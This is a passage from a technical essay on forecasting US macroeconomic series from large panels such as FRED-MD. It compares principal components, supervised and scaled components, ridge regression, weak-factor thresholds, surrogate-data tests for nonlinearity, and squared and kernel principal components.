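| Latest value of the factor (standard deviations) | Variance from coefficients | Variance from factors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.016 | ±1.98 |
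| −3 | 0.042 | 0.016 | ±2.02 |
| −13 | 0.708 | 0.016 | ±2.57 |

Even if the factors and coefficients were known, the interval would be ±1.96, so in normal months the unavoidable shock accounts for nearly all of it. Error in estimating the coefficients matters only when the factor is far from its mean, as in the pandemic. Error in estimating the factors matters more when they are weak. If only 11 of the 126 series responded to the factor, the third term, which measures this error, would rise to 0.18.

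Bai and Ng also showed that the usual standard errors of the coefficients remain valid if √T/N is close to zero. For 800 months and 126 series, the ratio is 0.22. The interval formula assumes a linear model, so the interval does not account for possible curvature in the true relationship.

### Large components that predict little

Principal components are uncorrelated with one another. In a regression of the target on r of them, the share of the target's variance that they explain in the sample is therefore

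R² = ρ₁² + … + ρ_r²

where ρ_j is the correlation of the target with component j. The eigenvalues do not appear. Suppose inflation has a correlation of 0.1 with an activity component that explains 16% of the panel and 0.5 with a price component that explains 7%. The activity component accounts for 1% of the variance of inflation and the price component for 25%. A forecaster who keeps only the largest component loses nearly all the useful information.

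Components with larger eigenvalues can be estimated more accurately, which is a reason to prefer them. But Kim and Swanson (2016), in *Mining Big Data Using Parsimonious Factor, Machine Learning, Variable Selection and Shrinkage*, argue that there is no reason to expect the largest components to be the most relevant for a particular target. Ordinary components are also the same for every target and every horizon. Gao and Tsay (2023), in *Supervised Dynamic PCA*, regressed several targets on each of 123 FRED-MD series and its lags. Labour market series were the best predictors of next month's industrial production and unemployment, while price series were the best for consumer prices.

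### Using the target to form the factors

Linear supervised compression keeps the factors linear in the data but uses the target when computing the weights. Gao and Tsay's method, supervised dynamic principal components, works as follows:

1. For each series i, regress the target y_{t+h} on the current value of the series and its recent past, x_it, x_{i,t−1} and so on. Choose the number of lags with an information criterion or by past forecasting accuracy.
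2. Replace the series with the fitted values from its regression, leaving out the constant.
3. Compute principal components of this new panel without standardising it again.
4. Regress the target on the components. If there are many, use the lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients and sets some of them to zero.
5. Put the latest components into the equation to get the forecast.

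After step 2, the variance of each column is proportional to how well the series predicts the target. Standardising again would undo this. In the earlier panel, a block of 20 regional indicators had a first eigenvalue of 10.5 and pushed a useful block of 20 series, with a first eigenvalue of 6.7, into second place. Suppose the target has a correlation of 0.3 with each useful series and, by chance, 0.065 with each regional one, which is a typical chance correlation in 240 months of data. Scaling each series by its correlation multiplies its block's eigenvalue by the square of that correlation. The eigenvalue falls to 0.60 for the useful block and 0.04 for the regional block, so the useful block now ranks first.

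Three other methods use the target differently:

- Scaled principal components, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, omit the lags. The forecaster multiplies each standardised series by its slope in a regression of the target on that series alone, and computes principal components of the result.
- Targeted predictors, from a 2008 article by Bai and Ng, drop series instead of rescaling them. The forecaster keeps the series that pass a significance test one at a time, or that survive a penalised regression on all of them, and extracts ordinary components from those. The same article also applied the idea to squares of the series, a nonlinear extension.
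- The three-pass regression filter, which Kelly and Pruitt published in 2015, uses no principal components. The forecaster regresses each series on the target over time to get its sensitivity, then regresses the N values of each month on these sensitivities. The slope for each month is the factor, and a third regression relates the target to it.

Supervision makes overfitting easier. Suppose all N series are independent noise, unrelated to the target, and the forecaster weights each by its sample covariance with the target, which is roughly what the three-pass filter does. The resulting factor has an in-sample R² of about N/(N + T). With 126 series and 240 months this is 34%, while an ordinary principal component would explain about 0.4%. Economic series are correlated, which reduces the number of independent chances to overfit but doesn't remove the risk. In a backtest, the forecaster must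 therefore repeat the supervised step at each date, using only the data available then.

In Gao and Tsay's theory, supervision has an advantage when the factors are weak and there are far more series than months. In simulations with 200 months and 500 series, of which only 10 responded to the factors, the root mean squared error was 1.68 for their method and 2.64 for ordinary components with lags, against a best possible value of 1. When 40 series responded, the errors were 1.12 and 1.18. FRED-MD has many more months than series, so it is closer to the conditions in which ordinary components also work.

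Their FRED-MD test covered the last 138 months, or 20%, of a sample from July 1962 to December 2019. The table shows each method's lowest one-month-ahead forecast error relative to that of the better of two autoregressions.

| Target | Supervised dynamic | Scaled | Ordinary, with lags | Ordinary, no lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
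| Consumer prices | 0.83 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

(The unemployment row leaves out one entry of 0.694, which looks like a misprint for 1.694.)

The table overstates the advantage of the supervised dynamic method, because Gao and Tsay tried 15 combinations of lags and factors for it and only three for each of the others. The lowest of 15 errors tends to be lower than the lowest of three by chance alone. With two factors in every method and one lag where the method has lags, the four root mean squared errors for industrial production are nearly equal, between 0.078 and 0.080. The gain for unemployment is more robust, since with two factors and two lags the supervised method's mean squared error was still about 10% below that of ordinary components with one lag.

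At longer horizons the method sometimes failed badly. Four months ahead, with a single factor, its root error for unemployment was 8.8 or 10.0, depending on the number of lags, against 2.0 for the autoregression. Gao and Tsay suggest that predictability fades with the horizon and that many factors overfit. Neither explains this result, because fading predictability would only raise the error to that of a constant forecast, and the model had only one factor. With the lasso, the error fell to 1.9, about the same as with ordinary components.

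Kim and Swanson provide some evidence on selecting series before extracting factors. They forecast 11 US targets with many combinations of factors and regression methods. The best model used factors from pre-selected series for one target at a one-month horizon, three at three months and four at twelve.

A forecaster can also select individual series instead of compressing them into factors. Wang and colleagues chose predictors from 768 candidates, made up of 128 FRED-MD series and five lags of each. Some of their selection methods forecast employment and consumer prices considerably more accurately than factors did, but the paper reports no such gain for industrial production. In their simulations, forward selection, which adds predictors one at a time and chooses the most useful at each step, did about as well as the most elaborate algorithm.

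### Ridge regression and random projections

In the notation of Boot and Keijsers, the forecast from ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients of all N series, is

x_T'(X'X + (NT/k) · I)⁻¹X'y

where x_T holds the latest values of the series, I is the identity matrix and a larger k means less shrinkage. In terms of principal components, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficient of each component by s/(s + 1/k), where s is the component's share of the panel's variance. The table shows these multipliers for k = 20, using variance shares like those in FRED-MD.

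| Share of the panel's variance | Ridge regression | Four principal components |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (first component) | 0.76 | 1 |
| 6.9% (second) | 0.58 | 1 |
| 5.1% (fourth) | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2.4% (eighth) | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.09 | 0 |

Random projections replace the principal components with random combinations of the series. The forecaster draws an N × k table of random numbers, uses its columns as weights to form k combinations of the series, and regresses the target on them to make a forecast. One forecast is noisy, so the forecaster repeats the procedure many times and averages the results. Boot and Keijsers used 1,000 draws. The average shrinks small components gradually, as ridge regression does, and in their simulations the two methods were practically identical.

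In theory, principal components, ridge regression and random projections converge at the same rate when the factors are strong. When the factors are weak (α = 0.5), the bound for ridge regression and random projections shrinks only like the eighth root of 1/N, so halving it would take 256 times as many series and months, compared with 16 times for principal components. This difference disappears if the idiosyncratic components are independent over time.

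Simulations by Boot and Keijsers show why practice can differ. With independent noise and a known number of factors, principal components always had the lowest error. When the noise had a monthly autocorrelation of 0.7, principal components became much less accurate in small samples with weak factors, while ridge regression hardly changed. Persistent noise can produce a component with more variance than a weak factor. A forecaster who keeps only as many components as there are true factors then keeps the noise and discards the factor, while ridge regression gives some weight to both. Keeping more components recovered much of the lost accuracy.

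Boot and Keijsers forecast 127 FRED-MD variables from 1980 to 2023, using moving windows of different lengths. When the window had about a sixth more months than series, principal components beat the two alternatives for about 10% of the variables. When it had a third as many months as series, they did so for close to 40%. In a second test, Boot and Keijsers kept the window at ten years and compared 40 quarterly observations with 120 monthly ones. Principal components beat ridge regression for 19.6% of 102 variables in the quarterly data and 12.7% in the monthly data.

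Consistent with the theory, principal components did relatively better when observations were scarce, but ridge regression was more accurate for most variables in every setting. Boot and Keijsers report only how often each method was more accurate and how significant the differences were, so we cannot tell from their results how much accuracy a forecaster would gain by switching.

### The accuracy record

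Stock and Watson's relative errors over 1970 to 1998, such as 0.57 for industrial production twelve months ahead, are among the strongest published results for linear factors. The gains over the benchmarks generally grew with the horizon. Stock and Watson also compared the factors with small vector autoregressions, leading indicators and, for inflation, the Phillips curve. They chose the leading indicators for inflation because these had predicted well in earlier studies, so that benchmark had some benefit of hindsight.

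The gains were smaller in later data. In 2006, Antonello D'Agostino, Domenico Giannone and Paolo Surico compared statistical forecasts based on 131 monthly series with naive forecasts and found that the ability to predict several measures of inflation and real activity had fallen sharply since the mid-1980s. The advantage of forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff and by professional forecasters over naive forecasts had also shrunk, so the problem was not specific to factor models.

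A model's relative error can rise while its mean squared error falls. Suppose a target has a variance of 8 and a model can predict half of it. The mean squared error is 4, which is 0.5 relative to a constant forecast. If the economy becomes calmer, so that the variance falls to 2 and the model can predict only a quarter of it, the mean squared error falls to 1.5 but the relative error rises to 0.75. McCracken and Ng's result that the first FRED-MD factor stopped helping to forecast inflation after 1990 fits this pattern.

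Factors may also help only at short horizons. *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices* examines the growth of output and investment, which are both hard to forecast. Diffusion-index models improved accuracy at short horizons, but the paper found no evidence that they extended the horizon over which forecasts had any value.

Kim and Swanson tested linear factors more broadly, with 144 monthly series from 1960 to May 2009. Besides ordinary principal components, they used two other linear methods, sparse components and independent components. Sparse components use a lasso penalty to set some weights to zero, so each depends on only part of the panel. Independent components must be statistically independent, which is stricter than being uncorrelated. For example, a symmetric variable and its square are uncorrelated but not independent, because the variable determines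 its square.

The table gives their relative errors one month ahead. A growing window uses all past data, while a rolling window uses roughly the last 12 years. Each figure is for the best of up to 14 forecasting models, some of which used no factors.

| Target | Ordinary, growing | Independent, growing | Sparse, growing | Ordinary, rolling | Independent, rolling | Sparse, rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
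| Unemployment rate | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Payroll employment | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Industrial production | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Consumer prices | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The best model used sparse or independent components for eight of the 11 targets at this horizon. Kim and Swanson's list of best models shows ordinary components ahead for seven targets at three months and five at twelve, though their text gives slightly different counts. A model with some kind of factors was best for at least nine targets at every horizon.

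I would not read much into the very low errors for sparse components, such as 0.27 for industrial production.

Ordinary components had almost the same errors with both kinds of window. With the rolling window, however, the error for sparse components rose from 0.27 to 0.88, and their error for the Treasury yield rose from 0.41 to 0.98. A real improvement of that size should not vanish when the forecaster drops the oldest data. At three months, the lowest error from sparse components for industrial production was 0.81.

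The figure of 0.57 for independent components is also puzzling. Kim and Swanson note that one can obtain r independent components by computing r principal components and then recombining them. Recombining the factors does not change a least-squares forecast that uses all of them, so under that procedure the gap between principal and independent components must come from another step, such as a different selection of factors.

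At twelve months, Kim and Swanson's lowest relative error for industrial production with ordinary components was 0.88, far above Stock and Watson's 0.57. The two studies cover different periods and forecast different targets. Kim and Swanson forecast growth in a single month a year ahead, while Stock and Watson forecast average growth over the whole year, which smooths out much of the monthly noise.

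### The hurdle for nonlinear methods

To justify its use, a nonlinear method should beat linear factors as well as an autoregression. In Kim and Swanson's test, linear factors had a relative error of 0.78 for next month's unemployment rate, so a neural network with a relative error of 0.85 would beat the autoregression but lose to the linear factors. For the ten-year Treasury yield, linear factors had a relative error of 0.94, and there may be little room for any method to improve on that.

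Nonlinear methods also need to be compared with a strong linear method. Ridge regression beat ordinary principal components for most FRED-MD variables, so a nonlinear method that beats only the components may have gained from shrinkage rather than nonlinearity. If the nonlinear method uses the target to form its factors, the linear benchmark should too, and both should try the same number of lag and factor settings. Errors for the period after the mid-1980s need to be reported separately because linear gains shrank then, and an average over the whole sample can hide that a method has not helped for decades.

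## What linear principal components can and cannot capture

A nonlinear compression step can improve a forecast only if the linear one loses useful information. An example with one latent factor shows when this happens. Let f be a normally distributed factor with mean 0 and variance 1, such as the state of the business cycle. Its square is large in both booms and slumps. Standardising the square gives g = (f² − 1)/√2. Because f is symmetric around 0, f and g are uncorrelated, even though f determines g completely.

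### Curved data that two components capture

Suppose a panel has 100 series and 200 months. Fifty series equal f plus noise, and the other fifty equal g plus noise, where g is a quadratic function of f. All noise is independent with variance 1. When f is −2, 0 and 2, the first group averages about −2, 0 and 2, and the second averages about 2.1, −0.7 and 2.1. A plot of the second average against the first traces a parabola.

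This panel has only one latent dimension, but linear principal components handle it well. They represent f and g as two separate factors, and each estimate has a squared correlation of about 0.98 with the true factor. Because the two groups are the same size, the eigenvalues are equal, so the components are arbitrary mixtures of f and g. This rotation does not affect a linear forecast that uses both components.

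A nonlinear method could describe each month with one number instead of two, but this would hardly improve the forecast. If the target depends on f alone, the linear equation has one unnecessary coefficient, which raises the squared error by about 1/T of the unavoidable part, or 0.5%. If the target depends on both f and g, the linear equation already has the right form.

### A perfect factor and a useless forecast

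Now let all 100 series equal f plus noise, and let the target equal g plus a shock. Volatility might behave like this if it rises when activity is either unusually strong or unusually weak. The first principal component is almost exactly f, so the compression step loses almost nothing. But f and g are uncorrelated, so the slope in the forecasting equation is zero and the forecast is always the historical average. Adding the square of the component to the equation would solve the problem.

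A linear equation in f captures none of the variance of f² when f is normal, because the normal distribution is symmetric. In general, it captures a share equal to s²/(k − 1), where s is the skewness of f and k is its kurtosis. If slumps are deeper than booms are high, and f has a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 5, the share is 25%.

Principal components of the squared series would also solve the problem, because the average of the squared series is close to f² plus a constant. A forecaster who used them would see a large gain from nonlinear compression, even though the linear factor was perfect and only the forecasting equation was wrong.

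### A factor too weak to detect

In a third panel, 90 series equal f plus noise and only ten respond to g. The noise variance is again 1. A factor's strength here is the sum of its squared loadings, so if the ten series have loadings of 0.25 on g, the strength of g is 10 × 0.0625 = 0.625.

*How weak are weak factors?* (Bykhovskaya, Gorin and Sodin, 2025) gives √(N/T) as the threshold below which principal components miss a factor. With 100 series and 200 months, the threshold is 0.71, so g is too weak. Even a panel of pure noise has some large eigenvalues in its sample covariance matrix, because series correlate by chance. With these dimensions, the largest is close to (1 + √(N/T))², or 2.9. With unlimited data, g would produce an eigenvalue of 1.625, which is well within the range that noise alone can produce. In large panels, the estimated direction of such a factor is at a right angle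 to the true one, so the estimate contains no information about the factor.

Above the threshold, the estimate improves gradually. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derived how closely it matches the truth in large panels. With s for the strength and c for N/T, their result for the factor is

squared correlation = (s² − c) / (s(s + 1))

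With loadings of 0.5, the strength s is 2.5 and the squared correlation for the factor is 5.75/8.75, or 0.66. The formula for the loadings has s + c in place of s + 1 and gives 0.77. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* attributes the loadings formula to Johnstone and Lu. The factor's figure is the relevant one for forecasting.

The table compares principal components with a forecaster who somehow knows which ten series respond to g and simply averages them.

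| Loading of the ten series | Months | Threshold | Squared correlation with g: principal component | Squared correlation with g: average of the ten series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 200 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 800 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

For the stronger factor, principal components come close to the best possible result, and the remaining error comes from having only ten noisy series. For the weaker factor, the ten series contain usable information, but principal components recover none of it at 200 months. About 256 months would be enough to cross the threshold. Removing unrelated series also lowers the threshold because it reduces N.

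Principal components would lose any factor this weak, whether or not it was the square of another factor. But because g is the square of f, the forecaster can also estimate it by squaring the first component. That component has a squared correlation of 0.99 with f, so its square has a squared correlation of about 0.98 with g. This estimate is far more accurate than the one principal components can extract from the ten series.

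The formulas assume independent normal noise with the same variance everywhere, so they may be too optimistic for economic series, whose noise is persistent and correlated. Bykhovskaya and colleagues reviewed about 120 papers that used factor models or related methods in five leading economics journals between 2015 and 2025, and found that the vast majority assumed strong factors without a formal check. Their procedure uses each observed eigenvalue to compute a confidence interval for the factor's strength. If the interval includes the threshold, one cannot rule out that the component is uninformative.

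### Why a few linear components can imitate a curve

The half-and-half panel was easy for linear components because a parabola lies in a plane. Other curves do not, but a similar argument applies to them approximately. Suppose each series is a smooth function of q latent variables plus noise:

x_it = η_i(f_t) + e_it

Let every latent variable lie between 0 and 1, and let no function η_i have a slope steeper than L. The following steps bound the number of linear factors needed to reproduce the noise-free part:

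1. Divide the range of each latent variable into intervals of length δ. This produces about δ^(−q) cells.
2. Replace the latent variables in each month by the centre of the cell they fall in. The values of the series then change by at most L√q·δ/2.
3. All months in the same cell now have identical values. The table of noise-free values therefore has at most δ^(−q) different rows, and its rank, the number of linear factors that reproduce it exactly, cannot be larger.

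A smooth nonlinear structure is therefore approximately low-rank, and the number of linear factors required depends on the desired precision and the number of latent variables. For δ = 0.1, the bound on the number of factors is 10 with one latent variable, 100 with two and 10,000 with four. The bound of 10,000 is uninformative for a panel with 126 series, which never needs more than 126 factors.

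Smooth functions need far fewer factors than this bound suggests, because polynomials approximate them well. Suppose each series is exp(b·f) before noise, where f is again standard normal and b differs between series. The table shows how many polynomial terms account for at least 99% of the noise-free variance when every b is at most the value shown. Principal components need at most that many factors to account for the same share.

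| Largest b | Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in f | Components needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | multiplies the series by 1.6 | 2 |
| 1 | multiplies the series by 2.7 | 4 |
| 2 | multiplies the series by 7.4 | 9 |

With several latent variables, the polynomial also includes their products. A quadratic approximation requires 2 terms for one latent variable, 14 for four and 44 for eight. A fourth-degree approximation for eight variables requires 494. The later terms usually explain little variance, so many would fall below the detection threshold. A few linear components can therefore approximate mild curvature in one or two latent variables. With many latent variables or strong curvature, linear components either require many coefficients or miss part of the structure.

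A few large eigenvalues therefore do not prove that a panel is linear. Agarwal and Singh (2021), in *Causal Inference with Corrupted Data*, examined 722 local labour markets in US Census data and found about five significant components, whether they used 13 variables or 30. They attribute this to many of the variables measuring nearly the same thing, and point out that a nonlinear factor model would also produce an approximately low-rank table. Some of the eight factors that McCracken and Ng found in FRED-MD could likewise be curved functions of others.

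### Local principal components

A curve looks almost straight over a short stretch. Feng (2026), in *Optimal Estimation of Large-Dimensional Nonlinear Factor Models*, uses this fact to estimate nonlinear factors without specifying the functions η_i. The method computes principal components separately in the neighbourhood of each observation. For a panel of months and series, it works as follows:

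1. Split the series into two groups.
2. For month t, use the first group to find the K months that were most similar to it.
3. Take the values of the second group in those K months and compute a few principal components from them.
4. Repeat for every month.

Some months look similar only because their noise happens to be similar. If the same series were used both to find the neighbours and to compute the components, this chance similarity would contaminate the components. Splitting the series into two groups prevents this when the noise is independent between the groups.

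Within a neighbourhood, q latent variables need q + 1 components, one for the average level and one for each direction in which the series can move. In the exponential example with b up to 2, two local components can replace nine global ones. Extra local components can capture the remaining curvature, which allows larger neighbourhoods.

A larger K averages out more noise, but the neighbours then cover a longer stretch of the curve, which is less straight. Feng proved that, under suitable conditions, the estimate of the noise-free values converges as fast as the best possible nonparametric regression would if the latent variables were observed. One condition is that differences in the latent variables must noticeably affect many series. Otherwise, the method cannot identify similar months.

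FRED-MD is small for this purpose. Suppose every series equals f plus noise with variance 1, and the forecaster matches months on 63 series, half of the panel. The average squared difference between two months then has a chance error of about √(8/63), or 0.36. Two months with the same f can therefore look as different as two whose values of f are 0.6 standard deviations apart. With 1,000 series for matching, this gap would still be about 0.3 standard deviations. Reducing K does not help, because the nearest months in the data are no longer the nearest in f. A distance measure that filters out more of the noise would do better, and Feng's theory allows a general choice of distance.

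The theory also assumes that the latent variables are independent across observations and that there are many observations in every part of their range. Business cycles violate both assumptions, because economic conditions persist from month to month and deep recessions are rare. Local principal components therefore have the fewest close neighbours in deep recessions, where curvature may be strongest.

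The companion paper *Causal Inference in Possibly Nonlinear Factor Models* (Feng, 2026) suggests diffusion-index forecasts as a possible use. The local components of one neighbourhood are not comparable with those of another, so a forecaster would also have to estimate the forecasting equation locally, using only the K similar months. With 800 months and K = 80, each equation would have 80 observations. Feng's applications instead estimate the effects of tax cuts on growth and of political connections on the share prices of financial firms.

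### Factors that leave no trace in correlations

In the examples so far, g raised the variance of the panel in some direction, and principal components missed it only when the effect was too small. A factor can also leave the covariance matrix unchanged. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) built a theoretical model with two factors, one of which has this property, in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*. The first, an ordinary factor, increases the variance in one direction. The second affects another direction, but the model scales down the variance there to the level of pure noise. Because the two factors are also uncorrelated, the second cannot be detected from the covariance matrix, however many observations there are.

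The factors are still dependent. In the main numerical example, the first factor is standard normal. The second equals +√2 when the first is more than 0.67 standard deviations from zero and −√2 otherwise, so it is a crude measure of turbulence. It is uncorrelated with the first factor but correlated with the first factor's square. The pair f and g has the same property.

Conde Mendes and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear versions of the smallest possible autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input through a narrow middle layer, which here has a single unit. The linear version is equivalent to the first principal component and finds the visible factor but never the hidden one. The nonlinear version applies a nonlinear activation function to the unit's input. With a suitable function, the network's weights line up partly with both factors, but because there is only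 one unit, it finds a mixture of the two and does not separate them.

Whether this works depends on the activation function. The hyperbolic tangent fails on the turbulence example, while ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, succeeds. The hyperbolic tangent is antisymmetric, so the network makes the same error on an observation and on its mirror image with all signs reversed. Training therefore cannot use information that reverses sign with the data, such as the average product of the second factor and the square of the first. If the dependence instead appears only in the cube of the first factor, the hyperbolic tangent works and ReLU does not. Several other common functions, such as GELU and the sigmoid, can handle both cases.

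All the nonlinear networks needed more observations than principal components did to find the visible factor. Principal components find that factor only if its variance exceeds √(N/T), the same threshold as in the weak-factor panel. A more specialised algorithm found both factors with the amount of data that principal components needed to find the visible one, but only because the factors were related. If they are independent, finding the hidden one takes far more data.

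In this model, lower reconstruction error also did not always mean better prediction. The linear autoencoder reproduced both old and new data more accurately than every nonlinear one, as it always will in a one-unit network of this form. But when predicting a label that depended on the hidden direction, the linear factor did no better than chance, while the successful nonlinear ones did much better. Among the nonlinear networks, ReLU reproduced new data less accurately than a related function, ELU, yet predicted the labels better once there were enough observations. A forecaster who picks the compression method that best reproduces the panel could therefore reject the one that forecasts best.

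In economic panels, a factor that influences many series normally makes them correlated with one another, which shows up in the covariance matrix. The noise would hide this only if its own correlations across series exactly cancelled the effect, which is unlikely to happen by accident. A panel is more likely to contain a factor that depends on a strong factor but whose own effect on the covariance matrix is too small to detect, as in the panel where only ten series respond to g.

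### Drifting loadings and sudden breaks

A panel can also depart from the linear factor model because its loadings change over time. Stock and Watson's 2002 theorem allowed for small drift. Let the loading of series i move from λ_i at the start of the sample to λ_i + δ_i at the end. With s_t for the fraction of the change completed by month t, the series is

x_it = (λ_i + δ_i·s_t)·f_t + e_it = (λ_i + δ_i/2)·f_t + δ_i·(s_t − ½)·f_t + e_it

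The last form has two factors, f_t with the average loadings and (s_t − ½)·f_t with loadings δ_i. The strength of the second factor is roughly the sum of the squared changes δ_i², multiplied by the variance of s_t. That variance is 1/12 if the loadings drift along a straight line and 1/4 if they all jump halfway through the sample, so a sudden change creates an extra factor three times as strong as a gradual change of the same size.

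Suppose 100 series are observed over 200 months, each with a loading of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, and each loading changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| How the loadings change | Strength of the extra factor | Above the threshold of 0.71? |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line drift | 0.33 | no |
| Jump halfway through the sample | about 1 | yes |
| Ten series reverse their response, the rest stay the same | 2.5 | yes |

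Random drift in the loadings does little harm to the first component. The changes largely cancel when the component averages across series, so the estimated factor is typically off by no more than about 2% at either end of the sample. If all the loadings shrink together, the changes do not cancel, but they affect only the factor's scale. The coefficients in the forecasting equation then become outdated.

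When a break in the loadings produces a detectable extra factor, the panel appears to have more factors than it does. The extra factor is one of the original factors with different loadings, so a forecaster who keeps both components can still recover the original. Keeping only one loses part of the signal in the series whose loadings changed. Along with the longer sample and the crises, breaks may therefore have contributed to the rise since 1970 that McCracken and Ng found in the estimated number of factors.

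A break in the loadings can also look like curvature. With one factor and two sets of loadings, the months lie along two straight lines that cross at the origin. A flexible nonlinear method could fit a curve to this shape, even though the relationship was linear in each period. Plotting the components with early and late months in different colours is a simple way to tell a break from curvature.

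### Looking for nonlinearity in a panel

A forecaster can check for nonlinearity by plotting the components against each other. In the half-and-half panel, the second component plotted against the first gives a parabola, possibly rotated. In larger panels, it is easier to regress each smaller component on the squares and products of the larger ones and see how much variance they explain. The forecaster can also regress every series on the factors and their squares and count the series for which the squares matter.

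It is hard to decide how much explained variance is too much to be chance. With 200 independent months, an irrelevant variable explains 0.5% of the variance on average. Economic components are persistent, so an irrelevant variable explains more, and the usual tables of critical values do not apply. Surrogate data can show how much to expect by chance. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) describes the general procedure, which is to choose a simple explanation of the data and an algorithm that generates artificial series consistent with it, compute a test statistic for many such series, and compare the results with the statistic for the real data.

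The null hypothesis in a surrogate-data test for nonlinearity is that a linear process generated the data. The standard algorithm for creating artificial series, or surrogates, under this hypothesis breaks each original series into sine waves of different frequencies. It keeps the size of each wave, which fixes the autocorrelations, and shifts its timing at random. In a panel, the shift at each frequency must be the same for all series to preserve the correlations between them. A refined version, IAAFT, also gives each surrogate the same set of values as the original series, so that an unusual distribution alone does not cause a rejection.

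Neither outcome is conclusive. If the real data look like the surrogates, either a linear process is an adequate description or the statistic cannot detect the difference. If they differ, nonlinear factors may not be the cause. The surrogates have the same average volatility throughout, so a break in the loadings, a calmer period such as the one after the mid-1980s, or a single extreme month can also cause a rejection.

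Topel (2026), in *Phase spaces of phase spaces*, applied surrogates to economic data on a large scale. The study began with 281,536 series from 17 sources, including Eurostat, the World Bank and the Federal Reserve's FRED database, and based its main result on 17,025 of them. Topel turned successive values of each series into a geometric shape, compared the shapes and estimated that about 7.3 dimensions describe the variety among them. He then repeated the analysis with IAAFT surrogates.

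| Data | Fall in estimated dimension with surrogates |
|---|---|
| All selected series | 38% |
| Unemployment and inflation (Phillips curve) | 43% |
| Output and unemployment (Okun's law) | 43% |
| Output and productivity (Solow model) | 36% |
| Interest rates | 44% |
| GDP | 24% |

The tests of the three textbook relationships use US data, while the full collection is global. In five of the six cases, the fall was outside the range that Topel's surrogates would produce 99% of the time; GDP was just inside it. The chart of these results averages ten surrogates per case. Establishing significance at the 1% level by ranking the real data among surrogates takes at least 99 of them. A 99% range based on ten therefore depends on an assumption about how the statistic is distributed.

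Topel concludes that linear methods can capture at most 56–76% of the geometry, and that this explains why they typically find only five to seven factors. The comparison is loose because his dimension describes how the shapes of individual series differ, while the number of factors describes how series move together. The number of factors also depends heavily on the criterion used to choose it.

The surrogate test measures geometry and does not use forecast errors, so a 38% fall in dimension does not imply a 38% gain in accuracy, or any gain. A good test would reject linearity in the half-and-half panel, because one component is a function of the other, but a perfect nonlinear factor would lower the forecaster's squared error there by only about 0.5%.

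## Nonlinear compression with squares, kernels and nearest neighbours

The simplest nonlinear compression squares the data before computing principal components. Kernel methods extend this idea to thousands of transformations of the series, and manifold methods map the months using the distances between them. All three end with an eigenvector calculation like the one for ordinary components, so they run quickly on a panel the size of FRED-MD.

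### Squares of the data and squares of the factors

A forecaster can use squares in three ways:

- Quadratic components are the principal components of [X, X²], a panel with 2N columns that contains every series and its square.
- Squared-data components are the principal components of X² alone.
- Squared factors are the squares of ordinary components. The forecaster adds them to the forecasting equation, and the compression step stays linear.

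The names of these methods vary between papers. Kutateladze compares two of them with kernel components, and *Real-time inflation forecasting using non-linear dimension reduction techniques* (Hauzenberger, Huber and Klieber, 2023) compares two of them with manifold methods and neural networks. A result for "squared principal components" means something different in each paper.

| Method | Name in Kutateladze | Name in Hauzenberger and colleagues |
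|---|---|---|
| Quadratic components, [X, X²] | squared principal components (SPC) | quadratic PCs |
| Squared-data components, X² | not used | squared PCs |
| Squared factors | PC² | not used |

Squaring gives turbulent months more weight. Hauzenberger and colleagues explain that in calm months the squares hardly move, so the forecast depends mainly on the target's own past, while in a crisis the factors move sharply and add information. With five factors, the average correlation between inflation and their squared-data components was 0.06 in expansions and 0.25 in recessions. For ordinary components it also rose, from 0.03 to 0.10. Part of both increases is probably due to chance, because recessions contain few months and small samples tend to produce larger correlations.

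Squared-data components do not distinguish a boom from a slump, since 2 and −2 have the same square. Quadratic components also include the original series, but the squares can outweigh them. The square of a standardised series has a variance equal to the kurtosis of the series minus 1, which is 2 for a normal series and 9 for one with a kurtosis of 10. Unless the forecaster standardises the squares as well, the series with the most extreme values will dominate the components.

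If the target depends on the square of a common factor, squaring the factor works better than squaring the data. Suppose a normally distributed factor f explains 16% of the variance of each of 126 series, and the rest is independent normal noise. The square of the series' average has a squared correlation of 0.92 with f², compared with 0.77 for the average of their squares, because squaring each series first also squares its noise. Squared data are useful when series move sharply in opposite directions, so that their average hardly changes.

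### Deriving kernel principal components

Quadratic components leave out products of different series. These products can matter, for example if a rise in credit spreads does more harm when unemployment is already rising. A panel of 126 series has 7,875 such products, and adding them to the series and their squares would give 8,127 columns. Kernel principal components, which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues introduced in the late 1990s, extract factors from all these columns without computing any of them.

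Let φ be the feature map, the rule that turns the N values of a month into M transformed values, φ(X_t). Stack the transformed months into a T × M table Φ and assume for now that its columns have a mean of zero. The ordinary principal components of Φ require weights v that solve Φ'Φv = μv, but the matrix Φ'Φ is M × M and may be enormous. The calculation can avoid it as follows:

1. Divide the equation by μ to get v = Φ'(Φv)/μ. The weights are therefore a combination of the transformed months, v = Φ'a, where a has only T entries.
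2. Substitute this into the equation and multiply by Φ. With K = ΦΦ', the result is KKa = μKa. Any a with Ka = μa solves it, so the forecaster needs only the eigenvectors of K.
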